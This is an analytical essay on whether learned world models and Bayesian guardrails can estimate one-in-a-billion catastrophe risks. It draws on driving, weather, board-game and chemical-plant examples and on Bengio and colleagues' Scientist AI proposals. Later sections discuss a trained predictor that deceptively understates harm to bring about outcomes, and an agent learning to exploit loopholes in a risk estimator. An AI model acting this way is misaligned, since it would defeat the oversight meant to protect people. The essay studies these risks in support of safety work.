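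$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. We think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put its chance in that case at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure would barely change it.

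One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a 1999 calculation of the risk that a particle collider would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The calculation took about 30 steps of reasoning and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

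An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

- Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory. He worked from the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through rock, and nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces additional heat.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had an adequate theory but too narrow a model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
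- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Castle Bravo is a clear case of a missing mechanism, in a field with good theory, expert designers and obvious stakes.

If $T$, $M$ and $C$ stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, and the calculations are independent of the other two, then the probability that all three hold is $P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$. Rare-event simulation mainly raises $P(C)$. For illustration, if the theory behind a world model has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate, the model itself a 1% chance, and the calculations a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one flaw is about 2.1%. If importance sampling and splitting removed all doubt about the calculations, that chance would fall to 1.1%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe given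 a flaw, the probability of catastrophe would fall from about 21 in a million to 11 in a million, which is still about 11,000 times one in a billion.

### Does doubt cut both ways?

A flaw could also mean that the report's figure is too high, and Ord and colleagues agree that the possible errors can cancel when the probability is ordinary. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the probability. If the report claimed near certainty, the same reasoning would lower it.

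Scott Alexander explains the asymmetry differently in a 2010 blog post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, we are back to what we would have thought without it, which is closer to 50%. A lottery is different because one ticket among a billion has a one-in-a-billion chance before we hear any argument, and rigging is no more likely to help the ticket's owner than anyone else. The formula therefore allows tiny probabilities, but not if we reach them from a much higher starting point through an argument that we trust less than the result requires.

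Alexander concludes from this that an argument we trust to 99% can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100. If engineers estimated from similar plants alone that some action at the chemical plant had a risk of one in 100,000, they would have to be about 99.99% sure of the world model before its answer could lower their estimate to near one in a billion.

### If doubt never goes away

Some chance of a flaw in a safety argument always remains, but Ord and colleagues say that a further argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the one before, and that a small remaining doubt may be acceptable given the stakes. They praise a 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments in this way. Its first argument is that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would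 already have produced black holes that the Earth had stopped. Even if that were also wrong, the long lives of dense stars show that dangerous black holes don't form.

They also deny that their argument would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks balance. Comparing an action with abstaining, as the 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues does, has some of the same effect.

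The formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the figure should be one in a million. The weighted average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### How likely is a catastrophe if the argument fails?

The weakest point is $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult part to estimate. Their collider example sets a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.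 They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

A commenter on Alexander's post argued the opposite, that the collider may be less dangerous if the theory is wrong. The theory that suggests microscopic black holes might form also implies that they evaporate, so if it is wrong, there is less reason to expect any black holes. An earlier collider gives this reply some support. Ord and colleagues report that it had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a danger.

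*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) avoids the question by using an upper bound on the collider's risk that consists mostly of the chance, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, that the safety assessment is flawed. The bound is valid but very loose, because it allows for disaster to be certain whenever the assessment is wrong.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally to assigning a probability such as 1% to a bold claim about the far future without offering evidence for it. He argues that bold claims are easy to invent and mostly incompatible with one another, so most must have extremely low probabilities. He doesn't discuss Ord and colleagues, but their one in a thousand is also an illustrative number. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that people disagree about which claims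 are implausible to begin with, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

How much this matters depends on the harm. For chemical plant explosions, engineers can get a reasonable starting figure from past records if the world model turns out to be worthless. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have only judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk, accepts that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but argues that people have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice. But if $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, the total in the one-in-a-billion example ranges from about two in a billion to one in 100,000.

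The chance that the argument is flawed is easier to study. Ord and colleagues had to estimate it from the retraction rates of scientific papers, which are of little use for judging a neural network. For a learned world model, more relevant evidence is how well similar models have predicted extreme events that happened.

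## Why are learned models weakest on the events the simulation looks for?

Rare-event simulation relies most heavily on a learned model in the situations the model has learned least about. The training data contain few catastrophes or none, and predicting them well does little to improve the usual training score. The search for failures then moves into situations unlike anything in the data.

### Training data without crashes

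If an event has a probability of one in a billion per case, a training set of ten million cases has only about a 1% chance of containing an example. Data collection can make the shortage worse. Most driving datasets come from drivers who brake or swerve in time, so even the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how this affects a model. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the car with the camera. They gave each world model a single frame and the path the car was about to follow, but not how other road users would move. The model generated a short video, and the researchers, who didn't know which model had produced it, recorded whether it contained a collision. When the frame came from half a second before the crash, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in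 only 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes, respectively.

The researchers also trained their own model, using crashes for about 41% of its training samples. It generated a collision in 86 scenes, so the frame and the path usually contained enough information to predict one. The model had an advantage because its accident videos came from the same dataset as the test scenes, though not from the same recordings. But it generated collisions in only 8% of ordinary clips from that dataset, which suggests that it had not simply learned to associate this kind of footage with crashes.

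When Vista and GEM failed to show the crash, it was most often because the car left its assigned path, for example by stopping. This is a serious fault in a model meant to estimate the harm probability of an action, because the video shows the result of a different action. In other cases the gap between the vehicles never closed, the scene froze, or the other vehicle faded from view.

The fault also affected decisions. In only six trials, the researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and used the models' videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's videos led to braking in 30% of the decisions and the new model's in all of them.

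In splitting, the chance that a near-collision becomes a collision would be one of the last factors in the product. If a model puts it at 9% when it should be 86%, the final probability is nearly ten times too low, even if every other factor is right. The percentages from the dashcam test suggest that the models trained on ordinary driving would make this factor too low. They don't estimate the factor itself, because every scene had ended in a crash and each model generated only one video per scene.

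Adding accidents to the training data helps a model recognise danger, but it doesn't help it estimate how often accidents happen. If one ordinary clip in 100,000 really leads to a crash, a model that generates a collision in 8% of ordinary clips would produce about 8,000 false collisions for each real one. The new model did better, with a rate of at most 1% on 100 clips from a standard driving dataset, but 100 clips are too few to show whether a rate is anywhere near one in 100,000. Such a model may be good at choosing between two manoeuvres but useless for estimating a tiny harm probability.

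### What an average score rewards

Even a huge error about a catastrophe barely changes a model's average log loss. Models that give a single forecast instead of probabilities have the further problem that they can score best by not forecasting an unlikely extreme. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of being 12°C hotter than usual in ten days and a 90% chance of normal temperatures. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 1.2°C above normal, which matches neither outcome. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median, which is the normal temperature.

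Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, which compared six emulators' forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi and ArchesWeather had the lowest errors for temperatures over land worldwide, and only they beat a forecast that gives the long-term average for the date. They did so partly by producing overly smooth temperature maps. In the regions affected by six recent episodes of extreme heat, FuXi's error was 30% higher than its global error, and ArchesWeather's was roughly 40% higher.

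FuXi uses a separately trained network for each five-day period. Its fine-scale patterns become much less realistic between day 10 and day 11, when it switches to the network for the longest forecasts. Decancq and colleagues take this as a sign that this network learned to smooth its forecasts more because smoothing lowers the average error.

The problem is worse in some emulators than in others. AIFS, from the European weather centre ECMWF, had nearly the same error in the heat events as globally. But ECMWF's physics-based model predicted a larger share of extreme heat than any of the six emulators. "Extreme" here means at least two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2% of the time if temperatures are normally distributed. If emulators have trouble with events that happen 2% of the time, we have little reason to trust them on one-in-a-billion events without further evidence.

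Models that generate many possible futures can avoid blurring them into one, but their training scores usually still average over everything they predict. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, according to Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. In driving videos, most of each frame is background. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that a model trained with equal weight on every part of the image makes good videos of routine driving but predicts nearby road users poorly. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users, an approach that works when people know in advance which parts matter.

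### Searching beyond the data

An adaptive sampler builds each round on the histories that came closest to failure. With a learned model, a history can come close to failure because the situation is dangerous or because the model is wrong about it, and the sampler selects both kinds. Each round also tends to move further from the training data, which then constrain the model's predictions less.

Suppose the real probability of a crash in some traffic situation is one in a billion. The model gets this right, except that in one run in a million it makes a parked car jump sideways into the road, causing a crash. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the glitch. In a rare-event simulation, the glitch would account for about 999 of every 1,000 crashes, and importance sampling would correctly estimate the model's crash probability at about one in a million.

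When an error makes a dangerous situation look safe, histories that pass through that situation don't appear close to failure, so the sampler moves away from them. The search therefore favors errors that exaggerate danger over errors that hide it.

A search can also produce events for which nobody has a good comparison. Meteorologists call an extreme event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulated such events with a weather model that lets a program calculate how small changes to the starting conditions affect the outcome. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. By repeatedly adjusting the starting conditions, they turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012 after an unusual turn to the west. The changes were small,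 but the simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. They found similar results for four other hurricanes.

A simulated storm like this one can be useful for emergency planning even if nobody knows its probability. A meteorologist can check some of its features, such as its warm core. But the record contains no storm of this kind, so meteorologists can't use it to confirm that the atmosphere would behave as the model does.

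### False catastrophes and missing mechanisms

A false catastrophe is a simulated disaster that couldn't happen that way in the world, like the crash with the jumping car. A missing mechanism is a real causal route to disaster that the model does not contain. If the model is right about every other route, its probability of harm is approximately

$$\mu_M = r - m + f,$$

where $r$ is the real probability, $m$ is the part of it that comes from missing mechanisms, and $f$ is the probability that the model gives to false catastrophes.

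Engineers can estimate $f$ by looking through a sample of simulated disasters, deciding which ones are false and adding up their weights. They can't estimate $m$ this way, because a missing mechanism never produces a simulated disaster to inspect. Removing the false disasters leaves $r - m$, which may be too low but can't be too high.

Removing unrealistic events from the simulation can therefore make the estimate worse. In the chemical plant, the real probability of an explosion is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the power cut that the model leaves out. Suppose the model also has a glitch that makes a tank burst at normal pressure, again with a probability of one in a million. Its total is then right by accident. The engineers inspect the simulated explosions, find that the glitch caused 999 in 1,000 of them, and remove those. Their estimate falls to one in a billion, which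 is a thousand times too low, even though they were right to remove each one.

They should still remove the glitch, since nobody can count on two errors cancelling. But they shouldn't assume the corrected figure is closer to the truth.

People who inspect simulations for false catastrophes may also reject real dangers, because a real danger can look absurd to someone who has never seen it. If a simulation of the Castle Bravo test had given the true yield, the bomb's designers might well have looked for a bug.

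### A missing rule in a board game

Missing mechanisms are difficult to study because researchers who know about one can usually add it to the model. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a single-author preprint, Aguilar Martín (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately leaving out a rule. In his experiments, a language model is given a description of a game and some example games, and writes the rules as a program that serves as the world model. An automatic check then compares the program with the true game on randomly played games, and accepts it only if it predicts every next position correctly (100% transition accuracy). A planner uses the accepted program to search for good moves.

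His main test used a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board, with an added rule. If the game reaches 100 moves and both generals are still on the board, the player with more pieces wins. Without the rule, the game is a draw. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, a rate $r$ of about 0.025. As in the rule of three, the probability that $N$ random games all fail to show it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-r)^N.$$

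The probability that 100 games all miss the rule is $0.975^{100}$, or about 8%. The check in the experiment used about 40 games, which gives 36%. Reducing the probability to 1% would take about 180 games. If the rule decided one random game in a million, 100 games would miss it 99.99% of the time.

If the rule never applies in the sampled games, a program that contains it and one that omits it make identical predictions about every position in the sample, so any score based on those predictions is the same for both. A learner might still select the correct program because of its starting assumptions or the written description.

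To measure how much the omission matters, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a program that was correct except for the missing rule. A planner using it played 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules. It won 40.4% of them, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the true rules. Yet the incomplete program was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in its planner's games.

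Programs written by a language model did worse. In 20 attempts with the rule left out of the description, nine programs passed the check. Those nine won 34.5% of their games, though they may also have had other faults. All nine passed on samples that happened not to show the rule. In the ten attempts where the sample showed it, no program passed, so the check worked when it had a relevant example.

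The expected cost of relying on the check is the cost of the omission multiplied by the probability of missing it:

$$\text{expected loss} = \kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

Here $\kappa$ is the loss in win rate, about 9 percentage points for the hand-written program. To check whether a rule too rare to appear in testing can still matter, Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100. The rule became harder to find in testing, because the share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%. It remained important in skilled play, since the share of games between planners that reached the limit stayed between 18% and 28%. The same could happen with a guardrail if an AI system's plans regularly lead to situations that are rare in the world model's data.

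The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Aguilar Martín had to search for a suitable rule. In Connect Four, the rules that made a real difference to skilled play also came up regularly in random games, so even a small check would have caught them. In the small games he tested with complete rules, every program that passed the check also predicted the planner's games almost perfectly.

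Even after he gave the language model 54 real examples of the missing rule in action, it wrote a program that omitted the rule. The examples did expose the fault, because the program no longer passed the check. When the description stated the rule, the language model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. He tested only one family of language models, and others may be better at inferring rules.

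Choosing the test games differently did help. In another experiment, he built a game with hidden information and a program that drew the wrong conclusions about what was hidden. The program passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a planner that knew the true rules exposed the fault. This fix requires the true rules, which a researcher has for a board game but not for the real world.

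### Storms that the model has never seen

Weather researchers can run a similar test by leaving storms out of a model's training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Sun and colleagues trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. The model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest class, and Sun and colleagues concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker storms. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar result on real weather records. Chalumeau and colleagues cite both studies but note that much of the evidence concerns models that give a single forecast.

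An event may also be new to one region but familiar in another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies this idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. A model trained on global weather can learn from extreme rain elsewhere and transfer what it has learned, so a local record is not necessarily beyond the model's experience. But translocation requires the mechanism to have operated somewhere in the data, and therefore cannot help predict a catastrophe that has never happened anywhere.

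Newer models that generate many possible forecasts predict some aspects of extreme storms well. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three of them with ECMWF's physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, the best of the three, FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, and the spread of their forecasts was poorly calibrated.

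Some of the error in wind speed may come from the training data. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the models first trained on, also underestimates cyclone winds. Further training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the bias. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a database of cyclones and forecast their intensity better than specialised models did. So the right data can correct this kind of error, provided someone has recorded the events.

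Another limit of the 178-cyclone test, and one that matters more for harm probabilities, is that it only included forecasts of cyclones that occurred. Chalumeau and colleagues explain that checking the probability of a cyclone would also require cases in which none occurred, which they did not study. Their results show that AI models can predict a cyclone's path well, but don't show whether the models generate cyclones at the right rate.

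The best evidence that learned models can extrapolate comes from StormGen, which Tsao and colleagues built to generate rainstorms over southeast Texas. They removed the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained the model on the rest. They then gave it the start of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's actual duration and its actual peak rainfall. The model did no worse on the most severe storms than on the others.

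This result counts against the claim that learned models can never go beyond their data. However, the researchers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, without specifying how long or intense the withheld one had been. Like Waymo's tornado, the storm was made on request, so it doesn't show how often the model would produce one unprompted.

The Harvey test also shows how far off the rainfall amounts can be. The researchers generated 64 versions of the storm from a single hour of rain. For two watersheds north of central Houston, the median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, against 168 in the reference data. The reference was within the range of the 64 versions, and one storm can't establish a bias, but StormGen's storms were too long and too wet in general. An error in this direction would make a flood seem too likely, which is safer than making it seem too unlikely.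 Tsao and colleagues say the model's frequencies and amounts need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate the probability of exceeding a given level.

For the worst storms, there may be very little data to calibrate against. Engineers in Houston design for the 100-year storm, which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. In 2018, the US weather agency NOAA updated its Texas estimates to include Hurricane Harvey, and its estimate of the 100-year rainfall around Houston rose by more than three inches, to roughly the earlier estimate for the 500-year storm. The estimated yearly probability of that much rain therefore rose about fivefold, even though Houston has comparatively good records and the event is far more common than one in a billion.

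## Does averaging over many theories of the world remove the problem?

The designers of a world model can answer part of this criticism by building doubt into the model. Instead of relying on one theory of how the world works, the system keeps many, and weights each by its posterior probability. The harm probability is then a weighted average:

$$P(H\mid a,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid a,\tau)$$

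Here $H$ is the harm, $a$ the action, $D$ the data and $\tau$ a theory.

Suppose the favoured theory gives a harm probability of one in a billion, and a rival with a weight of one in 10,000 gives 0.1. The rival contributes 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, to the average. This makes the average about 10,000 times the favoured theory's figure, and nearly all of it comes from a theory that is very probably wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula works the same way with just two cases, a sound argument and a flawed one. Using a list of theories avoids having to guess how likely a catastrophe is given some unspecified flaw, because each rival gives its own figure.

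Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI that ordinary training makes overconfidence likely, because when several theories explain the data equally well, a network can score just as well by relying on only one. If an action is safe according to that theory but deadly according to an equally good one, the network's answer depends on an arbitrary choice between them, which averaging over the theories avoids.

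Averaging would also help in the chemical plant. Suppose the engineers give a weight of 1% to a theory in which the chance of a power cut disabling all three valves is one in a million, and the rest to their original model, which puts the chance of all three failing at one in a billion. The average is about 11 in a billion. If the power-cut theory is true, that is still about 90 times too low, but the original model's estimate is 1,000 times too low.

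### Sampling theories as well as events

A simulation that estimates the average has to sample unlikely theories as well as unlikely events. If a program draws 1,000 theories according to their weights, it has a 90% chance of never drawing the rival with a weight of one in 10,000. It can then estimate the harm probability under the favoured theory very precisely and report one in a billion, when the correct average is one in 100,000.

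Importance sampling can fix this if the program knows which of the improbable theories are dangerous, but there may be a huge number of them. If it knows that the rival is dangerous, it could draw the rival half the time and multiply each of the rival's results by 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling. In 1,000 runs, we would then expect about 50 harmful histories and an estimate close to one in 100,000.

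Scientist AI would do most of this averaging during training. A neural network would learn to answer questions partly from synthetic examples, which the system generates from its theories. If the system generated a million examples of this action, only about ten would contain the harm.

A weighted collection of theories is itself a world model, so even a perfect average over them is a model's probability, and the circularity argument applies to it too.

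### A cautious bound

An average can also be too low when the true theory is in the collection. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. If that person expects harm and most of the others don't, averaging their views will understate the danger. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but if the collection included every conceivable theory, this would block every action. The paper therefore looks for a plausible theory that assigns a high probability to harm.

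The simplest version multiplies each theory's weight by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the first example, the product is about one in a billion for the favoured theory and one in 100,000 for the rival. The guardrail would therefore use the rival's harm probability of 0.1, which is 10,000 times the average.

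The paper proves that this bound eventually holds if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the theories are distinct and countable, and the true theory has a positive prior weight. With enough data, the true theory gets the largest weight. Any other theory with a larger product must then have a higher harm probability, so the bound can't be too low.

The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and for a rare catastrophe the amount needed may be far too large. Suppose the true theory has a weight of one in 10,000 and gives a harm probability of one in a million. The product of the two is one in 10 billion, smaller than the favoured theory's one in a billion, so the rule selects the favoured theory and the bound is a thousand times too low. If the two theories differ only about this catastrophe, every harmless action slightly increases the wrong theory's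 weight, and only the catastrophe itself could correct the mistake.

Real observations are rarely independent, since what an agent sees depends on what it has already done. Without independence, the true theory may never dominate the average. But the researchers show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is one in 1,000, there is at least a 99% chance that the weight never falls below one in 100,000.

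They use this to build a set of plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest harm probability in the set:

$$P(H\mid a,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in S_\alpha}P(H\mid a,\tau)\qquad\text{if }\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight and $S_\alpha$ the set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the bound holds from the start. It doesn't require the data to be independent.

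Choosing $\alpha$, however, requires a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory. This limit is easy to find with 1,000 equally weighted theories, but not with a prior that covers all possible explanations. If the true theory took 100 bits to write down and each bit halved its prior weight, that weight would be about $10^{-30}$. A cut-off that low would let in very strange theories, and some of them would probably make almost any action look dangerous. The researchers list this as an open problem, because even an arbitrarily large data set may be consistent with simple theories in which harmless actions count as harmful.

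### The exploding bandit

The toy game mentioned earlier tests these guardrails. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten options, each described by ten features that are present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and the agent learns about the list from the rewards it receives, which contain random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous.

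Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely. The experiment compared the two cautious guardrails with one that uses the average over all the theories and one that uses the true theory, which the agent does not know.

The guardrail based on the plausible set rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so the agent rarely died and earned little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The simpler cautious guardrail, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was about as strict as the plausible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

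The middle settings, where the agent could still earn something, had little theoretical backing. Since each theory has a prior weight of one in 1,024, the proof guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. In practice, the bound held much more often than the proof requires when $\alpha$ was large, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a real harm probability of one half, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

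Even the cheating guardrail, which knew the true theory, allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, would die 93% of the time.

This is a good test of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it is an easy case for a Bayesian system. The true theory is always one of the 1,024 and never starts with a lower weight than its rivals. The game also has no counterpart to the power cut, and ordinary rewards give direct evidence about the danger because an explosion is just a reward that is too large.

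### When the true theory is missing

An example in the same paper leaves out the true theory. A coin is fair, but the only theories in the collection are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands tails 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about ten, which gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for one of the wrong theories. After 10,000 tosses, the typical lead is about 100, and the odds are more than $10^{36}$ to 1. The lead changes sides infinitely often if the tossing continues forever, so a Bayesian reasoner becomes almost certain of one false theory and later almost certain of the other.

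The cautious rule doesn't help. If tails means harm, the real probability of harm is one half. But whenever heads are well ahead, the rule selects the theory that favours heads and gives a bound of 0.3, which is too low.

More generally, when independent data come from a theory outside the collection, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. A theory can be very close to the truth by this measure, and excellent for ordinary predictions, but still be badly wrong about a catastrophe, so the closest theory may be useless for estimating harm.

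One response is to make the collection of theories so large that it must include the truth. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow any causal model that people can write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, with no limit on its length. They give each model a positive prior weight and assume that at least one is correct. They support this assumption with the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. They think models written in these forms could express every known scientific model.

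Averaging over every theory that can be described is a good answer to the worry that the true theory can't be expressed. A power cut that disables three valves, for example, is easy to describe. But no computer can go through every description, so in practice a neural network has to propose the theories worth considering. The 2025 proposal compares this search to exploring the world's mountains with only an altimeter. You can measure the height where you stand and guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but you can't be sure you have found them all without visiting every spot.

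Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would at least prevent it from missing a known theory just because nobody had supplied it. It would help with the power cut, since other engineers have presumably thought of one. It would probably have helped less with the Castle Bravo test, where the bomb's own designers had left out the lithium-7 reaction.

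Limited computing power may also give too little weight to the theories that matter here. According to the same proposal, a detailed theory can be hard to calculate with, and poor approximations will tend to underestimate how well it fits the data. Its weight will then be too low. This puts a theory that describes a rare accident in detail at a disadvantage if a simpler one explains everyday events just as well.

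### A guarantee relative to the posterior

The 2026 paper addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a network that systematically understates harm in order to bring something about. The training never rewards the network, called the Predictor, for the effects of its answers. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

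$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ should be tiny because a serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, over 100 critical messages each. A guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice.

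The circularity enters through the definition of "dangerous". A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with never releasing a prediction. Both probabilities of harm come from the posterior. If the posterior gives almost no weight to the power cut, a Predictor that ignores the power cut matches the posterior perfectly and doesn't count as dangerous. One omission in the posterior could therefore make all 10,000 safety judgments wrong without any coordination between them, and none would count as an error under the theorem.

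The paper excludes harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and acknowledges that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". Ruling out a deceptive Predictor would still be valuable, because people could then take its estimates as an honest summary of the evidence.

The argument also assumes that the posterior's own guardrail is safe over a whole deployment, even when the risk is calculated with the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption because many individually acceptable risks can add up to a large one. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions.

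### Caution, margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to handle the remaining uncertainty, and the most relevant is averaging over theories. When the data leave it unclear whether a harmful mechanism exists, a correctly computed posterior should give some weight to theories that contain it, and the guardrail should then block more actions.

They also want the Predictor to avoid confidence that the posterior doesn't support. For example, it would fail their test at the 2% level if it gave an event a probability below 1% when the posterior gave it more than 2%. If training converges on the posterior, the share of deployment questions with such failures shrinks toward zero. They warn that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers, much as new experiments in untested conditions can overturn an established theory. Questions about catastrophes are likely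 to be among the rare ones. An agent might also seek out such questions, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists preventing an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem.

A safety margin can allow for the Predictor's errors. If its estimates are within 0.001 of the posterior's probabilities, a guardrail can enforce a threshold of 0.01 by blocking any action with an estimate above 0.009. But for a threshold of one in a billion, the error would have to be smaller than one in a billion. Otherwise, no estimate would be low enough to pass, and the guardrail would have to block every action.

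Abstaining has a similar drawback. In the chemical plant, refusing to open a relief valve could cause the explosion. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Neither the test for overconfidence nor the safety margin deals with errors in the posterior itself. The system relies mainly on averaging over theories to handle those errors, and averaging works only if the right theories have enough weight.

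### Where the weights come from

Data soon outweigh the prior for everyday events, but they may hardly change it for a catastrophe. Suppose two engineers at the chemical plant disagree about the power-cut theory. One gives it a prior weight of 1 in 2, and the other gives it 1 in 10,000. They then observe 100,000 actions without an explosion. If they have no other evidence, the first engineer's harm probability is now about 480 in a billion and the second's is 1.1 in a billion. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 400, almost the same as before the observations.

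Scientist AI would set each theory's prior weight by its length, halving the weight for every extra bit in the theory's description. If adding the power cut takes 14 bits, the longer theory starts with about 1/16,000 of the shorter one's weight. But the number of bits depends on the language in which the theories are written. In a language where the same addition takes 24 bits, the longer theory's weight and its contribution to the harm probability would both be about a thousand times lower. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

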